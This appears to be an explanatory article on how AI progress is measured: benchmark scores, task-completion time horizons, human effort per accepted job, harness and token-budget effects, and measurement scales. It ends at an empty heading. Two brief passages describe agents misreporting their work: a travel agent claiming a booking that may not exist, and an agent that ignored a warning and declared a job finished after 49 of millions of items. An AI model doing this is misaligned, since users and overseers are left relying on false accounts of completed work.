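# Choosing Measures of AI Progress: Benchmark Scores, Task Completion and Human Effort

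## Why AI progress is measured by proxy

Measuring AI progress means estimating how the abilities of artificial intelligence systems change over time. Today these systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write prose or code, answer questions and operate other software. Developers release new models several times a year, usually with a table of figures comparing each one with its predecessors and rivals. Companies use these figures to decide which software to buy, investors and forecasters extrapolate from them, and governments have begun to write rules that depend on them.

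Every figure in such a table stands in for a model's ability, which nobody can observe directly. An engineer can count the chips in a data centre or time a model's replies, but people who ask about progress want to know what the model can do. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares this to the study of personality, where psychologists infer a trait from answers to a questionnaire and then have to argue that the questionnaire reflects the trait. A quality inferred in this way, such as "mathematical reasoning" or "coding ability", is called a construct. Kearns adds that users and policymakers care less about a model's mark on a particular mathematics test than about whether it can do the mathematics in a tax return or an insurance quote.

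A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot measure. The most familiar proxy for an AI ability is the capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon (the abstract ability of interest), a task that should require it, and a metric that turns the answers into a number. In GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to grade-school problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Each step from phenomenon to metric can introduce error. A model can reason soundly but get no credit for a problem because it slips in the last subtraction. It can also get full marks by reproducing an answer it saw during training.

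Even pretraining loss, the obvious candidate for a more physical measure, is a proxy. It reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore get much better at what its users pay for with no change in its loss.

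AI progress is also hard to measure because it covers many abilities. If a new model writes better code than the old one but worse legal summaries, whether that is progress depends on how much weight each ability gets, which no measurement can determine. NIST, the US standards institute, states in a draft on AI measurement that it does not believe a single meaningful metric for all of AI is possible.

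### Three families of measure

An accountant who uses an AI system to keep clients' books might want to know whether this year's model is better than last year's.

One way to find out is to give both models the same 200 bookkeeping exam questions and count each one's right answers to get a test score.

Another proxy is the length of task a model can complete. Evaluators give each model whole jobs of increasing size, from filing a single receipt (a minute's work for a trained bookkeeper) to reconciling a month of invoices (three hours) or closing a quarter (nine hours), and note how long a job it can complete. The best-known version is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tracks this for leading models. These measures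 use the hours a skilled person would need as a scale of difficulty, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

The accountant can also add up the minutes a person spends explaining the job, checking the output and correcting it. This total is human interaction effort, and lower is better, provided the books are done to the same standard.

Test scores were a natural choice while models mostly answered questions. A 2026 feature in The Indian Express explains that they fit less well once developers began building systems meant to work alone for minutes or hours, because people wanted to know how long a job these systems could manage before getting stuck. Such a system is called an agent, which is a model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives nearly the same wording as the simplest definition available. A bookkeeping agent, for example, opens a file,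 runs a calculation, looks at the result, decides what to do next and repeats the process.

A model cannot do any of this unaided. It needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or in use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which runs a set of tests and records and grades the results. Anthropic points out that anybody who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. A figure can therefore rise even when the model has not changed. For example, last year's model may finish longer jobs if it is given a better spreadsheet tool. This is no problem for the accountant, who buys the two as a package, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how quickly models are improving.

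### How the measures come apart

If last year's model gets 150 of the 200 exam questions right and this year's gets 180, wrong answers have fallen from 50 to 20, a drop of 60%.

A month's books might have 300 entries, most of them easier than the exam. Last year's model makes ten mistakes in them and this year's makes four, again a drop of 60%. The accountant does not know in advance which entries are wrong, so they check every entry at ten seconds each, which takes 50 minutes with either model. Each mistake then takes a minute to fix, so the total human time for the month falls from 60 minutes to 54, a saving of one tenth.

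Both sets of numbers are correct. The new model makes far fewer mistakes, but the accountant still spends almost as long checking the books, because checking time depends on the number of entries and hardly at all on how many are wrong. A task-length measure could give a third result, since it depends on whether the new model can complete a whole quarter's books.

The accountant's time would fall sharply only if the model became reliable enough that checking one entry in ten seemed prudent. Checking would then take five minutes. Effort can therefore stay nearly constant through large gains in score and then drop suddenly. METR (2026) similarly notes that where reliability is what matters, going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, although both are five-point gains.

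Human effort can also fall while the benchmark score stays the same. Suppose a new version of the system gets the same exam score but links every entry to the original invoice. The links halve the time needed to check an entry, saving the accountant 25 minutes a month. But checking time can also fall because a bored accountant starts to skim, which looks like an improvement in the recorded times even though more errors reach the clients.

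### Error, and accuracy about the wrong thing

Figures for AI progress have two problems: they contain measurement error, and they measure something other than what people want to know. People often mistake the second problem for the first. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram has measurement error, which a better scale would reduce. But even a scale that is exact to the gram measures weight, so a better one won't help someone who wants to know how fit they are.

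Measurement error is the easier of the two to handle because it can be calculated. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so its accuracy plausibly lies within about four points either side of 90%. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates benchmark accuracy (how a model does on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (how it would do across the wider population of similar questions). The four-point margin applies to generalized accuracy. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is smaller because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary from run to run. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a particular test without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

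With 10,000 questions instead of 200, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.6 points. This would tell the accountant very precisely how well the model answers exam questions about bookkeeping, but nothing more about how well it handles a shoebox of crumpled receipts.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, but it applies to task lengths and stopwatch readings as much as to exam scores. Anthropic's guide to testing agents gives the example of a travel agent built on a language model. The agent may end a run by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that looked only at the closing message could give the same verdict every time and still be measuring what agents write instead of what they get done.

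One remedy is to make more modest claims. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of observed performance, not underlying competence, and says their meaning depends on how well the questions represent the subject. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want evaluators to borrow more from the social sciences, particularly by separating debates about a concept from debates about the instrument used to measure it. Two people who disagree about whether a model "reasons" may mean different things by the word, which more test data will not resolve, or they may mean the same thing and disagree about whether a given test measures it.

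Another remedy is to combine many tests. Kearns suggests that if a dozen benchmarks all claim to measure mathematical reasoning, the law of large numbers should help, and the thesis builds a statistical model to extract the common ability. This ought to work well against faults that differ from test to test, such as a wrong answer key in one and leaked questions in another, but much less well against a slant that the tests share. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks in a real workplace run into one another, their goals shift, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Averaging more benchmarks of this kind does not correct for that difference. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,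 argues that the best-known progress charts may be "narrowly correct" about a benchmark and badly misleading about work.

Even a valid benchmark can become saturated, which means that scores are so near the top that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. By default, it compares the best model with the fifth best and treats the gap as noise if it is within 1.96 standard errors. If the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still do better. Matching human performance is not a criterion, since models can all beat the average person and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation of a valid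 benchmark may just mean that models have mastered the task, but from then on scores stay flat even if the models keep improving.

### Who relies on the figures

Developers run tests constantly, often for routine reasons. A team that has changed its agent's instructions wants to know whether something that worked yesterday is now broken, and whether next month's model is worth switching to. Frontier companies also need to know whether a model is safe to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), many of them name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development and deployment. A typical score is of little use for these decisions, which require an upper bound, or some assurance that a model cannot do a certain thing. If a model gets everything right on a test, the result shows only that its limit is higher.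 *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 essay, discusses what to do as the tests that could provide an upper bound run out. Developers also want to know how much AI is speeding up their own research, which is the subject of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

Outside evaluators, such as METR and the government institutes that test models, mostly want to compare systems from different companies fairly. This helps explain the appeal of automatic grading, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) recommends because it can be used at scale and grades different models consistently.

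Buyers have a narrower interest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that organisations adopting AI use evaluations to judge whether a system can automate specific tasks of their own. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. Few of these readers can rerun a test or inspect its questions. For the accountant, who is in this group, human effort is probably the most informative of the three measures, though no vendor can supply that measurement in advance.

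To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs a measure with a long history and no upper limit. Task length meets these needs better than a percentage does. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster uses time horizons to explain why their January predictions for 2026 already looked much too conservative about a month later. According to The Indian Express, investors also study charts of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down.

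Governments want measures that give them warning and, increasingly, measures they can use as thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that any policy which takes effect when models reach a given capability relies on accurate evaluations of that capability. Some companies have begun to publish figures for this audience. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows the public, third parties and governments how much of the company's research AI now performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. A figure used as a limit has to meet a higher standard than one used only to inform. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold at each one until their ability to understand and monitor their models has caught up.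 If loss were the only limit, a company could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning without changing their pretraining loss.

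## Deciding what to hold fixed: the effort or the result

Anyone who compares two models has to hold either the effort or the result constant. They can give both models the same resources and see which does better work, or set a standard and see which model meets it with fewer resources. The two approaches can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, and they support different claims about how fast AI is improving.

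### Score curves

In a July 2026 review of metrics, METR describes both approaches with one object, the score curve s(x). This is the result that an agent or a person reaches on a task after spending x, where x can be money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Suppose an accounting firm scores each month-end close out of 100 and has these invented curves for two agents and a human accountant:

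| Budget | Old agent | New agent | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70 | 72 | 10 |
| $50 | 75 | 85 | 50 |
| $100 | 76 | 88 | 75 |
| $200 | 76 | 90 | 95 |

Most published evaluations report scores at a fixed budget, which is one row of the table. The new agent leads the old one by ten points at $50 and by two at $10. A single score is enough if scores level off early as the budget grows, because the choice of row then hardly matters. If scores are still rising, they depend on the budget as well as the model.

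In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how much token budgets affect results. About 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges were solved only when agents could use 10 million tokens or more. For one recent model, the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A score taken while performance is still rising with budget is therefore a lower bound, and a series of such scores can understate the rate of progress as well as its level. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI suspects that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work.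 A small budget can also be useful. METR notes that evaluators sometimes cap the budget because the models would otherwise all score too high to tell apart.

The same table also shows expenditure at fixed score, which is how much each agent must spend to reach a given score. To reach 75, the old agent needs $50 and the new one a little under $20. This measure suits a buyer who already knows what score they need, and researchers often use it to track falling prices. It can't be calculated when a model is unable to reach the target. The old agent levels off at 76, so no budget will get it to 85. This is a serious limitation because METR sees some reason to believe that new models mainly make it possible to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have achieved at any price.

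Human-equivalent expenditure is what it would cost for a person to match the score an agent reaches on a chosen budget. The evaluator reads this cost off the accountant's curve. The old agent's $50 run scores 75, which costs $100 of the accountant's time. The new agent's $50 run scores 85, which would cost about $150 if the accountant improves steadily between the last two rows. (The time horizon is a similar but coarser measure, because it records only whether the agent passed.) People who have never seen the scoring rules can still understand "$150 of accountancy". But if an agent scored 97 and no accountant ever scored above 95, the measure would be undefined.

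For now, agents tend to score higher than people at small budgets and lower at large ones. In the table, the accountant overtakes the new agent at around $170. METR (2026) calls this crossing point the expenditure horizon. If agents came to beat humans at every budget, the curves would never cross and the horizon would have no finite value. METR expects the ratio of human cost to agent cost at a set score to remain useful. For the new agent at 85 points, this ratio is 150/50, or 3. It can still be calculated when agents win at every budget, since a person may reach the same score by spending more. It is undefined only when no person can reach the score at any price. METR suggests in the same paper that evaluators could then describe agents the way economists describe human research effort, for instance in dollars per 1% improvement.

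A buyer who knows how much a point is worth to them can combine score and cost in a single figure. At $2 a point, the $10 run is the best choice in the table for both agents, and the new agent is worth $4 more than the old one. At $10 a point, the $50 run is best for both, and the new agent is worth $100 more. The new agent's advantage therefore depends on how much the buyer values a point.

If the table were a graph of score against spending, a benchmark would compare scores along a vertical line, because everyone spends the same amount. An effort measure holds the standard fixed, so it would compare spending along a horizontal line. Effort measures also count only part of the cost. METR's review would include every expense in x, even the computing bill for experiments, whereas human interaction effort includes only people's effort. An agent that used $500 of computing to save an accountant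 five minutes would do well on an effort measure even though its total cost would be very high for the time saved.

### Human time per accepted job

In most office work, the obvious result to hold fixed is a job that somebody accepts. If a person gives the model one attempt and does the work by hand when it fails, the average human time is:

human time per accepted job = instruction + review + (failure rate × time to redo by hand)

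Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and a person does it by hand whenever the model fails. The old model takes 4 minutes to instruct and 6 to review, and it fails 30% of the time, so the average human time per job is 4 + 6 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes. The new model fails only 20% of the time, but its output is longer and its mistakes are harder to spot, so review takes 14 minutes. The average human time rises to 4 + 14 + 0.2 × 60 = 30 minutes, even though the pass rate has risen from 70% to 80%.

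The lower failure rate saves six minutes a job, but the extra review adds eight. The new model would have taken less human time than the old one if its review had taken less than 12 minutes. It would also take less on jobs that take more than 80 minutes by hand, provided instruction and review took no longer than they do on these jobs, which is doubtful.

A person can often repair a failed attempt without starting again. If a repair takes 20 minutes, each job takes 16 minutes of human effort with the old model and 22 with the new one, so the old model's advantage grows from two minutes to six. When failures are quick to fix, the pass rate matters less relative to the time spent reading.

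The formula also depends on the reviewer catching every failure. If the reviewer misses half of the new model's failures, only 10% of jobs go back for rework, and the recorded time drops to 4 + 14 + 6 = 24 minutes. The new model then appears better than the old one, but one in ten jobs is accepted despite having failed. A figure for human time means little unless someone has separately checked that the accepted work was good enough to accept.

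### The same calculation on professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, makes almost the same calculation for real occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into test tasks covering 44 occupations. Other experts in each field then compared unlabelled deliverables from models and humans. For the 220 tasks in the speed analysis, the professionals reported that the job took an average of 404 minutes by hand, while an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt.

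Their formula for the expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H. M is the model's running time, R the review time, H the time by hand and w the model's win rate, meaning how often graders preferred its work to the human's. GPT-5 ran for about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12. The results for four OpenAI models, as multiples of an unaided expert's speed, were:

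| Model | Win rate | Running time only | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The running-time column ranks the models in the reverse order of how much time they save. GPT-4o replies fastest, but using it this way would have taken longer than working without it, because people would have spent nearly two hours reviewing work that they usually had to redo. An attempt saves time on average only if the win rate exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for these tasks, and o4-mini's win rate is only just above that. Retrying with a model below this threshold loses more time, because every further attempt needs another review.

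These models are well out of date and current ones would win more often, but the formula limits the possible speed-up. Even with a win rate of 100%, at GPT-5's running time, the expected time would be 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it spent on review. That is about 3.6 times faster.

The calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions, because the test gave each model a complete brief. In a real office, somebody would have to write that brief, and by the same calculation, 45 minutes of writing would cancel GPT-5's whole advantage. A shorter brief would take less time to write, but when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

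The definition of failure probably matters more than either of these. The formula counts a complete redo for every deliverable that did not beat the human's, although many were usable. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those had needed redoing, the expected time would have fallen to roughly 185 minutes and the speed-up would have been about 2.2 (a rough figure, since it applies the 29% to ties as well as losses). Changing the standard of acceptance therefore changes the result much more than switching from o4-mini to GPT-5.

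Patwardhan and colleagues list other limits, which could bias the estimates in either direction. The retry figures may understate the benefit of using the models, because a person would probably improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The calculation also leaves out the time that supervisors spend checking human work. But it also omits the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses and could easily outweigh all the time saved.

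### What "twice as good" would require

Thirty minutes is twice as long as fifteen, but a score of 80% on a test does not mean twice the ability of a score of 40%. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by differences of this kind. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* explains that any rescaling that preserves this order preserves all the information. On an interval scale, equal gaps stand for equal differences, and the only rescalings allowed have the form y = a + bx, with b positive. Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes Stevens as saying that the zero is a matter of convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit can be chosen,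 and a doubling stays a doubling in any unit.

An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, because it compares the size of this year's gain with last year's, and saying that one model is twice as good as another requires a ratio scale.

Sceptics argue that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. A measure with imperfect construct validity usually still gives the right order. Somebody who gets 180 questions right on a bookkeeping exam is probably a better bookkeeper than somebody who gets 90, but we can't conclude that they are exactly twice as good. Gaps in scores would reflect the sizes of gaps in ability only if the measure tracked the ability almost exactly, and no one has shown that any measure does.

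How much capability a longer time horizon represents depends heavily on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all AI research had achieved up to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of minutes, it added about 1.3 doublings, a large but not absurd step. Minutes form a ratio scale, so Opus 4.6's horizon really is about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's, but that is a fact about task length, and a claim about capability would need further argument.

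The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to build an interval scale directly, by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, says that absolute values mean nothing but that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The arbitrary zero is harmless, as it is for Celsius. The weak point is the S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. On the standard curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts for as much as going from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though the broad picture would probably not change much. It is harder to defend the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch.

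Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. One of the three is the time horizon, which Epoch converts to logarithms before looking for a change in trend. A steady doubling counts as constant progress on that scale but would look like acceleration if plotted in hours.

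Three measures show a bend, which makes a quirk in any one scale a less likely explanation, but sceptics reply that the scales may share a quirk. Many new tests of mathematics and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time as reasoning models. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones did, a constant rate of improvement could show up as a bend in all three lines. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, had no bend. That fits the sceptics' account, but it also fits Epoch's suggestion that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's restrictive format. Epoch adds that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to rule out a bend.

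METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is a harder case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR takes this to mean about two years of progress in one. The calculation is sound if index points are equal intervals, because a ratio of two rates does not need a true zero. But the confidence interval covers noise in the data, not the possibility that points at the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down. METR had other grounds for its conclusion, including staff interviews and internal figures that Anthropic removed from the public version, and it restricted the claim to "well-specified tasks". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development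 amid slowdown calls* opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, although it gives the restriction further down. The sceptical argument does not undermine the claim that growth in the index has accelerated, but a claim about capability in general needs METR's other evidence, much of which outsiders cannot see.

Even calling one model "better" than another can mislead, because measures sometimes rank models differently. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post about pretraining loss, gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876 and its o3 a loss of 0.902. Lower is better, so GPT-4.5 leads on that measure, but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. AISI likewise finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test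 suite. "Better" is safe when the measures rank the models the same way, or when the speaker says what the model is better at.

Comparisons that hold the result fixed don't depend much on how the score is scaled, because they use it only to establish that two pieces of work are equally good. In the accounting firm's table, the old agent's $50 run and the accountant's $100 of work both score 75. If the firm squared all its scores, both would become 5,625, and the accountant would still need $100 to match the agent. But the gap between the two agents at $50 would go from 10 points to 1,600. Delays are also unaffected. If one company's model matches a rival's score nine months later, the lag is nine months on any scale that keeps the order. We can therefore claim that the human time per accepted job has halved without a theory of what capability is, as long as the standard of acceptance hasn't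 changed.

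## Building and reading a capability benchmark

A benchmark score depends on the choices of the benchmark's builders as well as on the model. The builders have to define an ability, pick tasks that require it, write a grading rule, choose a harness and a budget, run the tasks enough times, and state how uncertain the result is. Readers can check these choices in the same order.

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark builders make these choices. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out most of those, and human experts then kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance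 and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### Defining the ability and sampling the tasks

An accounting firm building its own test of bookkeeping first has to decide what bookkeeping includes, for instance whether a bookkeeper should notice that a receipt is missing and ask the client for it. Otherwise, the firm's partners will interpret the same score differently. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases the ability combined smaller ones, which the reviewers recommend scoring separately. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, requires both reading comprehension and logic, so a model that misreads a question gets the same zero as one that cannot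 reason. The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning".

A builder can check a definition against other tests, using two criteria from psychology that Kearns describes. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If the firm's bookkeeping scores track a general-knowledge quiz as closely as they track other bookkeeping tests, the firm is probably measuring something much broader than bookkeeping. Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review included a comparison with similar benchmarks.

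The firm then needs tasks, which it can draw from a defined population of work or from whatever is at hand. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenient material and another 27% used some, while 17% used at least some random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenient material can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many benchmarks borrow from, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The firm would have a similar problem with old professional exams, in which every invoice is complete and legible. It would discover this if a model did well on the exams but much worse on a random sample of last month's client files.

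### Writing the grading rule

A strict automatic rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it can mark good answers wrong. Most benchmarks (81%) used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, while 17% used a language model as a judge and 13% used human ratings. With exact matching, a model that answers "$1,200.00" gets no credit if the stored answer is "1200". About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format, and producing that format can itself be difficult for a model. The simplest way to find such faults is to read a sample of the failures. If many of the failed answers are right in substance, the score partly reflects formatting.

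The scoring rule also determines what a score of 100% means. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, gives players no instructions, so they must work out the goal themselves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level is worth (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes every game but takes twice as many actions as this person on each level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

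### Choosing the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, had scored 100% or 70.3%, depending on the harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the official results for GPT-6.2 Astra and for Sol, a cheaper model in the same series. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

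| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,100 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI had investigated the standard one in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings to let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

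ARC Prize now reports scores from both a standard and an adapted harness, because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write down for later. The adapted harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. A company that will use the model through OpenAI's own software should care more about the adapted score. The standard harness is more uniform for comparing developers, but it isn't obviously fairer, because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

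Testers who allow adapted harnesses must decide how much adaptation to accept. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. In an earlier experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill in the first result presumably came from the people who wrote the harness.

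The choice of harness can also change the gap between two models. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 15 points below Astra on the standard harness but less than two points below it on the adapted one, where both are close to the maximum. A buyer who saw only the adapted scores might reasonably choose Sol to save money, but one whose own software resembled the standard harness would have good reason to pay for Astra.

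A more basic mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% but not the 62.7%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to how OpenAI used the higher figure. Comparing that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% gives a gain of 92 points in about two months. On the standard harness alone, the gain was 55 points. That is still very large, but two-fifths of the apparent gain came from switching harness.

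### Setting the budget

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was about to solve it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how often this matters. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones, and allowed each model to submit many answers to the same task. The average gains over the usual budget were:

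| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

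The gains are not directly comparable, because the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eighty-fold, while the Terminal-Bench budget grew by less than half. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit, whereas 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference on HealthBench.

Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues examined where the newer models' advantage came from, using the five benchmarks and a set of hacking challenges. On all six, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks. They solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test that stops every model early would miss many of the harder tasks that only the newer models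 can solve.

The study's scoring was generous, however, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. Extra tokens could therefore never lower its score. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission reduced the solve rate on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it was not. An accountant's agent has no answer key, so the smaller gain is a better guide to what it could do in the office.

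Some models fail because they manage their budget badly. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into efficient tools for large workloads, and gives each agent 5 million tokens. Many ran out, and some of these did substantially better when the researchers removed the limit. But 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. One agent saw a shortened view of its input file, ignored the warning, and concluded that there were 49 items to process when there were millions. It submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

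To check whether a token budget was too small, a reader can see whether the curve of score against tokens is still rising at the limit. If the builders publish a single score instead of a curve, the next best evidence is the share of runs that hit the limit.

### Running repeats and reporting uncertainty

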